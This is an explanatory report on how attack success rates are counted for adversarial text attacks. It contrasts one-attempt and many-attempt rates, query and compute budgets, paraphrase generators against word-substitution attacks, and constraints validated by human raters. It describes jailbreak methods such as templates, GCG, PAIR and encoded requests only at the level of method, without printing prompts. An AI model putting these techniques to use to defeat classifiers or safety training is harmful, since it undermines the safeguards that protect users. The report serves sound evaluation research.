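# Evaluating adversarial text attacks when methods produce different numbers of outputs

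## What an attack success rate counts

An adversarial text attack produces text meant to make a language model fail, either by mislabelling an input or by complying with a request it should refuse. Researchers run such attacks to find out how easily a model fails and whether a defence helps, and they usually report the outcome as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Rates of 80% and 50% from two methods may not count the same thing, because some methods return one text for each test item, while others return hundreds and score a success if any of them works.

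The older family of attacks targets classifiers, models that assign a label to a text. The attacker changes a few words or characters to try to flip the label while keeping the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*. A sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect". They break every such attack into four parts: a goal function that defines success, constraints that limit how far the text may drift from the original, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that chooses among them by repeatedly querying the model.

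The newer family of attacks targets chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. The attacker rewords the request, wraps it in a story, translates it or appends a string of odd characters until the model complies. Researchers call this jailbreaking. A flipped label is obvious, but a person or a program has to read a chat model's answer to judge whether it has really complied.

### One request through the pipeline

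Suppose an attack method rewords each of 100 test requests in five ways. The five rewordings of a request are its candidates, and together they form its output set. The target model, the one under attack, answers all five. Every call to the target model is a query, whether or not anyone later scores the answer. A selector may then pick one of the five answers, typically the one that a scoring model rates most harmful. The judge, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, classifies the answer it receives as a success or a failure, and the request scores one or zero accordingly. If 31 of the 100 requests score one, the attack success rate (ASR) is 31%.

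That figure doesn't record how many rewordings worked, so a request counts the same whether one of its five rewordings worked or all five did. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, when the number is a fraction of goals.

The selector and the judge can be the same or separate. The choice affects the score because a separate selector can keep a successful answer from reaching the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used three arrangements. Its keyword check passed a request if at least one answer contained none of the listed refusal phrases. Its trained classifier judged only one answer per request, which a separate scoring model had picked. Its language-model judge scored every answer and kept the highest score,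 so it was also the selector.

One experiment can give very different success rates, all correct, depending on what is counted. In an early jailbreak study, *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined each of 77 human-written jailbreak templates with each of 100 questions and gave the resulting 7,700 texts to Llama-2-7B-Chat with its randomness switched off. An average of 0.96 templates worked per question, so about 96 texts succeeded, or 1.2%. The best template worked on 20% of the questions, at least one of the best five worked on 47%, and at least one of the 77 worked on 54%.

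### ASR@1, ASR@k and the best single text

Three of these quantities need exact definitions. Let the test hold n requests, and let pᵢ be the probability that one attempt on request i succeeds, where an attempt is one answer that is eligible to count. ASR@1 is the average of these probabilities:

ASR@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

It describes a test in which the attacker gets one attempt per request and nobody picks that attempt by its result. For ASR@k the attacker gets k attempts. Let qᵢ(k) be the probability that at least one of the k succeeds on request i. Then

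ASR@k = (q₁(k) + q₂(k) + … + qₙ(k)) / n

In an actual test, the tester sees only whether each attempt succeeded, and calculates the share of requests with at least one success. In many tests, attempts on a request stop after the first success, so k is the maximum number of attempts per request, and easy requests use fewer attempts than hard ones.

The third quantity holds the attack text constant across requests. For each text t in a set T, let s(t) be the share of requests on which t succeeds. Then

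best-single-text rate = the largest s(t) among all t in T

ASR@k takes the best result for each request and then averages over requests. The best-single-text rate averages each text's results over requests and then takes the highest average, so on the same results it can never exceed the share of requests on which any text in T works. The two rates also measure different dangers. If a single template works on 20% of requests, a person can copy it from a forum and paste it in front of any question. To reach the 54%, they would have to try 77 templates on each question.

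Chouldechova and colleagues treat any attack success rate as an estimate of some quantity in the world, which statisticians call the estimand, and argue that two rates are comparable only if their estimands are. An appendix to their paper classifies the estimands they found in jailbreak papers. The table below lists the paper's name for each estimand and the corresponding term in this report.

| Name in Chouldechova and colleagues | What the attacker may vary | A request succeeds if | Term here |
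|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Nothing | The one answer succeeds | ASR@1 |
| Top 1 of K | K random answers to the same text | Any answer succeeds | ASR@k |
| Top 1 of T | The attack text, request by request | Any text succeeds | ASR@k, with k the number of texts |
| Top 1 of Φ | The target model's sampling settings | Any setting succeeds | ASR@k, with k the number of settings |
| Best 1 from T, transfer | One text for all requests, from a set built on other data | That text succeeds | Best-single-text rate on new requests |
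| Best 1 from T, in-sample | One text for all requests, picked on the test requests themselves | That text succeeds | Best-single-text rate on the same requests |

The last two rows differ in more than how successes are counted. When someone picks the best of 77 templates by its score on 100 questions, that score reflects both the template's quality and its luck with those questions, and the luck does not carry over to the next 100. Yu and colleagues guarded against this in a later experiment by choosing five templates on one set of questions and scoring them on another.

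Published papers use these names inconsistently, "top-1" most of all. Yu and colleagues use it for the success rate of the best single template over all questions. Chouldechova and colleagues use it for at least one success among K tries. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call their rate top-1 because they generate a single highest-likelihood answer for each attack prompt. Yet for one of their 17 methods, which varies the target model's sampling settings, they draw 50 answers and count the question as a success if any of them succeeds. Readers have to check a paper's methods section to learn what "Top-1 ASR" means in its results table.

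### How extra attempts raise the rate

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

q(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a request on which one answer in a hundred slips through, the formula gives:

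| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success at p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

The 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which one method had 392 sampled answers per request and the other had one. The attack is no better in the last row of the table than in the first, because each answer is equally likely to be harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* likens the change to marking a student on any of K tries at a question instead of on the first try, which are both reasonable but different measures.

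Independence is a strong assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula need not describe adaptive attacks, in which each rewording depends on the previous answer. Such an attack can succeed more often than the formula predicts if it uses refusals to improve the next rewording, or less often if it keeps trying variations of one failed idea. The formula also fails when the target model answers deterministically, because a hundred attempts with the same text all get the same answer and are equivalent to one. Finally, p varies from request to request, and this turns out to matter most.

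### Why one rate does not give another

Two attacks with the same ASR@1 can have very different success rates when each request is attempted more than once. Suppose each attempt by attack A has an independent 10% chance of success on any request, while attack B always succeeds on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, both have an ASR@1 of 10%, and more single-attempt data won't distinguish them. With ten attempts per request, attack A succeeds on 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of requests, and with a hundred it succeeds on nearly all of them. Attack B stays at 10% in both cases.

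These two are the extreme cases. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at small p and then flattens, so for a given average p, ASR@k is highest when p is the same for every request and lowest when it is concentrated on a few requests. Any attack with independent attempts and an ASR@1 of 10% therefore has an ASR@10 between 10% and 65%. ASR@10 doesn't determine ASR@1 either. An ASR@10 of 65% fits both attack A and an attack that always succeeds on 65% of requests and has an ASR@1 of 65%.

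What would settle the matter is the whole distribution of p across requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write the rate accordingly, with f(p) for the density of requests at each single-attempt probability:

ASR@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

ASR@1 is only the mean of that distribution. At large k, the outcome depends on the requests with p near zero, and those probabilities are hard to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a test cannot resolve probabilities smaller than one over its number of samples. If p is one in a thousand, 100 sampled answers will contain no success nine times out of ten. The request then looks the same as one on which the attack can never work, although 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success.

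The best-single-text rate is no better as a basis for conversion, because the result depends on whether different texts succeed on the same requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's answers. They ran it with each of its three instruction templates, which scored 53%, 55% and 69% against Mistral-7B after three rounds. Trying all three would have given 69% if their successes had overlapped as much as possible, and 93% if they had been independent. The measured rate was 88%, so the templates mostly complemented each other, which could not be inferred from the 69% alone. A second method, which teaches the model a letter code and then makes the request in that code, produced a wider spread on the same target. Its 36 settings averaged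 16%, the best reached 81%, and each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting. That last result calls for some caution, because each extra candidate also gives the judge another chance to count a worthless answer as a success.

### What a comparison can hold equal

The obvious remedy is to give both methods the same allowance, and there are at least four kinds to choose from. Equalising one can leave the methods orders of magnitude apart on the others.

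**Texts returned.** Attacks on classifiers normally return one altered text per input, which makes them look like single-attempt methods. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports how many times such attacks query the classifier before returning that text. On one set of restaurant and business reviews, a method that replaces the most influential words first averaged 344 queries per review and succeeded on 92.3%. A swarm-based search averaged 62,346 queries and succeeded on 96.6%. Both methods query the classifier throughout the search and can stop when the label flips, so a successful text has already been tested on the classifier before it is returned. By the definition above, this is not ASR@1, because the search selected the text by its result.

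Equalising the number of **attempts judged** is suited to measuring what a user gets by asking k times, but it doesn't fix how many answers a method sees along the way. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a rewriting method could draw up to 25 answers from the target model, though only its five final revisions went forward to selection. PAIR could draw nine answers, and three attempts went forward. A fixed limit also hides how many attempts each success took. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that complies at once and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt, and with a limit of ten, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

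**Queries made.** A cap on queries suits an attacker who faces a hosted model with rate limits or account bans, but it is hard to agree on what counts as one query. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that needs access to the model's weights, appends a string to the request and improves it step by step. Ehghaghi and colleagues count each GCG step as one query from a budget of ten, the same as a single pasted template, although each step runs 128 candidate strings through the target model. Chu and colleagues had a similar problem with "step", which meant a round of optimisation in one method and a call to the target model in another. They redefined it as one modification of the prompt, with a maximum of 50, but still had to give GCG a separate count of 500.

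**Computation spent.** Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting arithmetic operations, which measures gradient steps, helper models and judge calls in the same unit. Against an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, GCG, PAIR and a set of stock templates all reached 100% success within ten steps, but to succeed on half the requests they needed 59, 11 and 9 trillion operations per request respectively. The difference in computation can be far larger when a method does nearly all its work before producing the one answer that is judged. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that under GCG's default settings, generating that answer takes less than 0.01% of the computation. Limiting a rival method to one judged answer therefore equalizes only that small share. Equal computation is not automatically fair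 either, because operations on an attacker's own machine use electricity, whereas each call to someone else's model costs money and risks detection.

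## One paraphrase chosen from thirty-two against word-substitution attacks

In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to rewrite reviews and tweets so that a sentiment classifier would mislabel them. The model can produce dozens of rewrites of the same text, while the word-substitution attacks they compared it with return at most one. They argued that counting a success if any rewrite worked might be unfair to those attacks, so they kept one rewrite per input, though they chose it after testing 32 on the classifier.

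The team first trained mT5, a multilingual language model, to paraphrase, and then trained it against the classifier. Its score rose as the classifier lost confidence in the correct label, and also rewarded keeping the original's meaning and language. Training against the classifier requires access to its weights, because each correction to the generator is calculated by working backwards through the classifier. The targets were two copies of DistilBERT, a small model from 2019. The team had trained one on Amazon reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and the other on tweets in those languages plus Arabic.

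The two competing attacks, mBAE and mCLARE, are multilingual versions of English attacks from 2020 and 2021. Each uses a language model to suggest words that fit at a given position, and keeps editing the text until the predicted label changes or it reaches its query limit. mBAE only replaces words, while mCLARE can also insert and merge them. Both start a new search for each input.

### From 32 texts to one

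A language model writes a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Beam search is a way of getting several likely texts out of it. The program keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the most probable results. The survivors usually descend from the same partial text, so 32 beams tend to give 32 near-copies. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, dealt with this by splitting the beams into groups. The first group runs an ordinary beam search. Each later group ranks its possible extensions by

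log-probability + λ × dissimilarity from the earlier groups' texts

where λ sets how much weight variety gets. In the simplest version, a token loses points each time an earlier group has already chosen it. Roth and colleagues used 32 beams in 16 groups, or two beams per group.

The target model then labels all 32 texts. The team throws out those that leave the label unchanged and ranks the rest by a quality score:

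Q = 0.75 × similarity to the original − loss of language confidence − 0.6 × drift

Drift measures how far the generator's word probabilities have moved from those of the paraphraser it started as. The method returns the text with the highest Q.

The label-flip rate is an ASR@32, even though the method returns only one text per input. The selector chooses only from the candidates that flipped the label, so an input counts as flipped whenever any of its 32 candidates succeeds. Discarding the other 31 does not change the rate.

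Vijayakumar and colleagues call the best score in a list of k outputs its oracle accuracy. They treat it as an upper bound because someone translating a sentence has no reference translation with which to find the best of k outputs. An attacker who can query the target can check each text with one query. Roth and colleagues count these queries, so they plot the generator at 32 queries although it returns one text.

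### What the validated success rate accepts

A flipped label is worthless if the new text is gibberish or means something else. The multilingual study therefore reports a validated success rate (VSR), the share of attacked inputs whose returned text flips the label and also passes three automatic checks:

| Check | Measure | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | BERTScore, which compares the two texts' words as a language model represents them | 0.6 |
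| Same language | Confidence of a language detector | 0.5 |
| Fluency | BARTScore, based on how probable a language model finds the text | −11 (loose) or −9 (tight) |

The one-candidate rule can lower the generator's VSR. Q does not include BARTScore and uses a different similarity model from the VSR, so the paraphrase with the highest Q may fail the fluency check even when another of the 32 would have flipped the label and passed every check. Applying the three checks directly when selecting the paraphrase could raise the VSR but not lower it.

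The similarity threshold, however, favors the generator. Roth and colleagues set it at 0.6 to leave a margin below the paraphraser's score of about 0.65 before adversarial training. In their published examples, the word-substitution texts score between 0.92 and 0.99 on similarity and the generator's texts between 0.71 and 0.82, so a stricter threshold would have rejected the generator's texts first.

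The checks also miss some changes of meaning. In one example, mCLARE inserts a negation into a favourable review, and the classifier relabels it as negative. The altered text has a similarity of 0.96 and passes all three checks. In another, the generator turns a French customer's complaint about a battery into praise for it, and this also passes. Both count as validated successes, even though the classifier labelled the altered text correctly each time.

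### Curves from 16 to 4,096 queries

The success of the word-substitution attacks, mBAE and mCLARE, depends on how many queries they may make, so the team ran each with limits from 16 to 4,096 queries per input and plotted success against the limit. At 32 queries, the generator did far better than both. mBAE did better than mCLARE at small limits and worse at large ones. In many cases at least one of them overtook the generator, but only with 512 or more queries, at least 16 times the generator's 32. All three methods did badly on Arabic.

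The word-substitution attacks do poorly at small query limits partly because they use their first queries to find the words worth changing. BAE-R, the English attack on which mBAE is based, deletes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. On a 20-word review, this takes about 20 queries before the attack has replaced any words. The generator learned during training what tends to work, so it can skip this step.

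The plots show the generator as one point for each fluency threshold, averaged over three training runs, but give each rival a full curve. A reader therefore can't tell how the generator would do with one text, or whether 1,024 texts would keep it ahead of mCLARE. The time per query also differs, with mCLARE taking about ten times as long as mBAE. Researchers still compare word-substitution attacks at several limits. *LBA* (2026) does this for attacks that see only the predicted label, plotting how much of the text each attack changes and how similar the result is to the original.

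### Forty-eight queries against fifty-two

A second paper by the same team, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024), kept every candidate. The team trained an English paraphraser by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to write texts that receive a higher numerical reward. The reward increased as the target classifier became less confident, but was zero if the text broke any of five constraints on meaning, grammar, length and phrasing. At test time the paraphraser wrote 48 texts per input, and the input counted as a success if at least one of them changed the label and met the constraints.

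The paraphrase attack was compared with nine word-level attacks under the same constraints. The table shows results for four of them on film-review extracts (Rotten Tomatoes) and financial news fragments (Financial PhraseBank).

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Rotten Tomatoes: queries | Financial PhraseBank: success | Financial PhraseBank: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 on average | 50.9% | 72 on average |
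| BAE-R | 65.2% | 53 on average | 60.4% | 76 on average |
| IGA | 86.9% | 512 on average | 76.1% | 860 on average |
| Most expensive word-level search | 93.9% | 976 on average | 91.2% | 1,331 on average |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% | 48, fixed | 88.1% | 48, fixed |

Roth and colleagues stress the comparison with TextFooler, in which the paraphraser reaches 85.5% at 48 queries and TextFooler reaches 67.7% at 52. The two query counts measure different things. The paraphraser always uses 48 queries, the size of its whole set, even when the first text works. The rival methods stop as soon as they succeed, so their figure is the average number of queries needed to find one successful text.

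To count both methods' queries in the same way, suppose the tester checked the paraphraser's texts in random order and stopped at the first success. If m of the 48 texts work, this takes 49/(m + 1) queries on average, or about 2.3 when m is 20. Inputs on which no text works still take all 48. The paraphraser averaged 19.6 successful texts per input on Rotten Tomatoes and failed entirely on 14.5% of inputs, so its overall average is between about 9 and 20 queries, depending on how unevenly the successes are spread across inputs. Alternatively, the tester could limit TextFooler to 48 queries per input. This would cut off its longer searches, so its 67.7% could only stay the same or fall. Either correction favours the paraphraser, so the published table understates its advantage in queries at test time.

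The 85.5% may overstate the paraphraser's usual success rate. For each of eight settings, Roth and colleagues trained three versions and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They then chose the setting with the best test results to compare with the rival attacks. On Rotten Tomatoes, the eight settings ranged from 37.3% to 85.5%. The paper's text also gives 61.9% as the success rate of beam search on this dataset, without reconciling it with the 85.5% in the table. The paper reports large differences between training runs. If 61.9% is the average across runs, TextFooler did better than a typical paraphraser.

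A single text from the paraphraser also succeeds much less often than the full set. On average, 19.6 of the 48 texts worked, so one picked at random would succeed at most 41% of the time, less than half the reported 85.5%. On Financial PhraseBank, an average of 27.6 of the 48 worked, so a random text would succeed at most 58% of the time, compared with the reported 88.1%.

### Whether to keep the other texts

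Keeping the extra paraphrases gives a generator more chances to succeed, and a respectable score can come almost entirely from those chances. In a further test on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, Roth and colleagues included the original paraphraser, which had no training in attacking classifiers. On average, only 1.9 of its 48 texts fooled a classifier based on BERT, a standard language model, but it still scored a success on 42.2% of the questions.

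Extra candidate texts can change an attack's ranking considerably. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) present a newer attack that trains a stand-in for the target model and writes its texts against the stand-in. None of these texts is tried on the target before the scored test, so a result with one candidate is a true ASR@1. Against a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, one candidate succeeded on 50.6% of inputs, behind three of the ten rival attacks. With five candidates the rate was 82.7%, ahead of all ten. Five independent candidates with the same chance on every input would have reached 97%, so the five tended to some extent to succeed on the same inputs. Average similarity to the original texts was about the same, at 0.949 with five candidates and 0.954 with one.

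The comparison with five candidates was unfair in the number of texts returned, since the rivals returned one each, but not in the number of queries, at least at test time, because each of the ten rivals averaged 7.7 or more queries per input.

The main weakness of the one-candidate rule is that it compares only what the methods return and ignores what they tried. The rivals return a single text partly because of their software. Roth and colleagues explain that TextAttack, the standard library for such attacks, returns at most one text per input. They note that a search could continue past its first success, but that nobody had studied how to find further texts efficiently. An earlier abstract, *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022), lists the ability to produce many successful texts per input among the paraphraser's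 advantages, as something word-level attacks "cannot easily do".

Keeping only one text hides the advantage of finding several that succeed. Someone trying to post the same false story past a filter many times needs many different wordings, and so does a developer collecting examples to train a better classifier. For both, the useful measure is successes per query. On Rotten Tomatoes, the English paraphraser found one success for every 2.4 queries, while TextFooler needed 52 queries to find its only success.

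That ratio exaggerates the difference because many of the successes are nearly the same text. Ordinary beam search, which gave the paraphraser its best scores, produced candidates that differed only slightly, in some cases by a capital letter or a truncated number. More diverse search lowered success from 85.5% to 57.7% with six beam groups and to 37.3% with 48, in models trained at the same sampling temperature.

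Some successes were also false because the text no longer had the original's sentiment. Three of the authors judged successful texts from the financial dataset without knowing which method had produced each one. By majority vote, 59% of the paraphraser's texts kept the original sentiment, compared with 50% of those from the strongest word-level attack. Other studies partly address this problem by holding the permitted word changes or the text quality constant across attacks.

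The right count depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker gets a single submission and cannot test it beforehand, the relevant measure is ASR@1, which Wang and colleagues measured and neither of the 2024 papers reports. If the attacker can test texts on the target, it is fairer to compare methods by number of queries, and the multilingual study's plot is a sound way to show this. If the attacker needs many texts, the evaluation should count distinct, valid texts per query, but no such count exists for either paraphraser. The same choice arises, with much larger sets of outputs, for generators that write attack prompts for chat models.

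### The cost of training

These query counts exclude training, which uses the target model heavily. In each pass through its Rotten Tomatoes training data, the English paraphraser generated one text for each of 2,972 originals. After each pass, it generated 48 more for every training original and for each of 367 validation originals, partly to measure progress and partly to update the reward. The target therefore had to score up to 163,000 texts per pass, and training could run for up to 100 passes. The final test, with 359 inputs and 48 texts each, took about 17,000 queries, so a single training pass can use nine times as many queries as the test.

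The multilingual study had a similar overhead. After every 24 batches of five training texts, the team generated 16 candidates for each validation example and scored them against the target. For the Amazon reviews, which had 1,000 validation examples, each check required scoring 16,000 texts, half as many as a test of 1,000 inputs with 32 candidates each.

The query axis leaves out the queries used to train the paraphraser, and whether it should include them depends on the attacker's access to the classifier. Attackers who can download the classifier can train against their own copy, which takes only computing time. The English paraphraser took between 4 and 64 hours to train on one graphics card. If the classifier runs on somebody else's server, training would take far more queries than the attack itself, and those queries would be hard to hide.

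Training is a one-off cost, however, so its share per input shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Let T be the number of training queries, g the generator's queries per input and r the rival's. The generator has used fewer queries in total once the number of inputs N satisfies

N > T / (r − g)

Take a hypothetical generator with T = 200,000 and g = 32, and hypothetical rivals that reach the same success rate at various costs:

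| Rival's queries per input (hypothetical) | Inputs at which the totals are about equal |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 202 |
| 512 | 417 |
| 128 | 2,083 |
| 64 | 6,250 |
| 32 or fewer | never |

Against a rival that uses 512 queries per input, training saves queries overall after a few hundred inputs. The method of Wang and colleagues reaches that point much sooner, because its stand-in model learns from only 50 texts labelled by the target. Their table lists one or five queries per input and leaves out those 50, which add only 0.05 queries per input over 1,000 inputs but five per input over ten.

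The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from one input to the next, which is true of mBAE and mCLARE but not of every word-level attack. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) fits a simple statistical model to the queries made on earlier inputs and uses it to predict which words to change next. This cut the average number of queries by a factor of 3 to 30 without loss of effectiveness. An eightfold cut would reduce the hypothetical rival's queries from 512 to 64 and move the break-even point from 417 inputs to 6,250. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion also built a generator that learns from its earlier successes and failures against a particular classifier and then needs fewer queries. All such learning is specific to the target, so if the classifier's owner replaces it before the attacker reaches the break-even point,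 the attacker may have to repeat the training.

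## Search spaces, query limits and text quality in tests of text classifiers

A word-substitution attack returns one text, but it picks that text from an enormous number of possibilities, and the experimenter's settings determine how many there are. Two of the attack's four parts, the transformation and the constraints, fix the range. Yoo and colleagues call the texts that remain the search space:

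S(x) = all texts T(x) that satisfy every constraint

Here x is the original text and T(x) is any text that the transformation can make from it. The search method only determines which of these texts to test on the target model, and in what order. If each of W words has m possible substitutes, there are (m + 1)^W − 1 altered texts before the constraints remove any. For a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word, that is about 3.7 quadrillion.

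Loosening a constraint adds texts to the search space and removes none, so an exhaustive search would succeed at least as often in the larger space. Real searches test only a tiny fraction of the texts, but they also tend to succeed more often in a larger space. A new attack with looser constraints can therefore beat an old one even if its search method is no better. Yoo and colleagues found that papers often changed the search method and the constraints at the same time. One paper claimed that its sampling method was superior to an earlier genetic algorithm, but it had dropped the constraints that kept the genetic algorithm's texts close to the original meaning.

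### Ten searches in three spaces

To separate the two effects, Yoo and colleagues ran the same search methods in three fixed search spaces. They attacked BERT and an older recurrent network, using 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 sentences from film reviews and, for BERT only, 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. One space took its substitute words from word embeddings (numerical representations in which similar words lie close together), and the other two used the dictionaries WordNet and HowNet. All three required the same part of speech and a minimum similarity of 0.9, though they measured similarity in different ways.

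The table shows success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search method | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Replace the most influential words first | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy: test every single replacement, keep the best | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
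| Beam search: keep the best eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The choice of search space mattered far more than the choice of search method. Greedy search's success rate rose from 39.5% to 93.2% when only the space changed. Replacing words in random order with HowNet substitutes succeeded on 72.3% of reviews, compared with 47.2% for the most query-intensive search with embeddings. On the short SNLI sentences, a better search made almost no difference. With embeddings, greedy search succeeded on 19.8% of them using seven queries each, and the particle swarm succeeded on 20.1% using 1,248.

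Yoo and colleagues also plotted success against a query limit, up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the other two datasets. On both sets of reviews, the methods that rank words by influence did well within a few queries, and greedy and beam search overtook them later. This is because doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the queries a ranking method needs but quadruples them for greedy or beam search. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm lagged behind on the reviews.

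They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word ranking for longer texts or when time is short. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or the particle swarm, although the swarm used about six times as many queries for a success rate only 1.2% higher on average. They see little use for the genetic algorithm, which needed more queries than eight-beam search in 11 of 15 settings and beat its success rate in one.

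Texts produced by methods that share a search space can still differ in quality, because the constraints set only a minimum quality. With HowNet, beam search changed 2.4% of the words and the particle swarm changed 6.1% on Yelp reviews that every method had attacked successfully.

Later work took up the proposal to compare attacks within the same search space. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) compared their method with each of four rival attacks, using that rival's search space each time. Against BERT on film reviews, their method scored from 71.1% to 98.4%, depending on the search space. *PivotAttack* (2026) allows 100 queries per text and includes large language models such as Qwen and Gemma among its targets. It leaves out inputs that these models refuse to answer, so its success rates cover only the remaining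 inputs.

### Thresholds set by human readers

None of this shows whether the texts in a looser search space are any good. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, used human readers to test the texts from two attacks, the original genetic-algorithm attack and TextFooler. TextFooler, described in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces influential words first and accepts a replacement only if a sentence-similarity score stays above a threshold. Ten online workers compared each altered text with its original and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

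The wording of the question affects readers' answers. Readers asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes if the texts share most of their words, even when one changed word reverses the meaning.

Morris and colleagues then used such ratings to set stricter thresholds. Workers judged whether swapping one word for another would preserve a sentence's meaning, and the team used their answers to choose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Using that minimum, the team generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, the average reader agreed that the meaning was preserved. The team added a grammar checker and attacked BERT again without changing TextFooler's search.

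| Dataset | Success, original constraints | Success, stricter constraints | Meaning rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The word threshold caused most of the fall in attack success. On film-review sentences, removing this threshold raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

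The same experiment reversed a published ranking. In the published results, TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack, but it used a looser word-similarity threshold (0.5 rather than 0.75). Under identical constraints, the genetic search did slightly better on film-review sentences, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries. Tightening the constraints lowered success by about 80 points, far more than the difference of less than four points between the two searches.

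The low rates under strict constraints do not measure how rarely valid attacks exist, because a threshold that gives an acceptable average also rejects some texts that readers would have accepted. Readers often disagreed with each other. At the chosen threshold, an average of only 5.6 of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers. Morris and colleagues note that some attackers do not need such strict constraints; a spammer, for example, may not care whether the text is grammatical.

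Another approach is to leave the attack unchanged and have people check its output. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does this to estimate a "real" success rate, which counts only texts that human annotators judge to have kept the original meaning. This avoids relying on an imperfect similarity score, but it can underrate an attack, because an input counts as a failure if the returned text fails the check. An attack that applies the constraint during its search can discard the bad text and look for another.

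### Longer lists and larger budgets

The size of the search space also depends on how many substitutes an attack considers for each word. According to *BERT is Robust!* (2021), TextFooler considers the 50 nearest words in an embedding, while BERT-Attack takes 48 suggestions from a language model. The attack in *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2020) used only 12. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so this attack replaces "pieces" of one or more characters, which can be words or whole phrases.

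In that study, success rose significantly as the list grew. The team warned that longer lists may harm meaning and fluency, but called this "intuitive" and did not measure fluency at different list lengths. Their evidence for a trade-off comes from comparing methods at fixed settings. On Weibo posts, the piece-based attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 35% and a character-based attack to 27%, but readers rated the piece-based texts slightly more fluent, at 4.2 out of 5 against 4.0.

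*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) did measure similarity on English texts as the list grew, and it fell by less than 2%. This small drop is less reassuring than it seems, because the attack discards texts below a similarity threshold, which limits how far the average can fall. TextFooler's texts had also passed a similar automatic check before readers gave them 3.28.

The number of words an attack may change has a similar effect. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), attacks limited to three replacements used few queries and had low success rates, and the number of queries rose as the limit increased.

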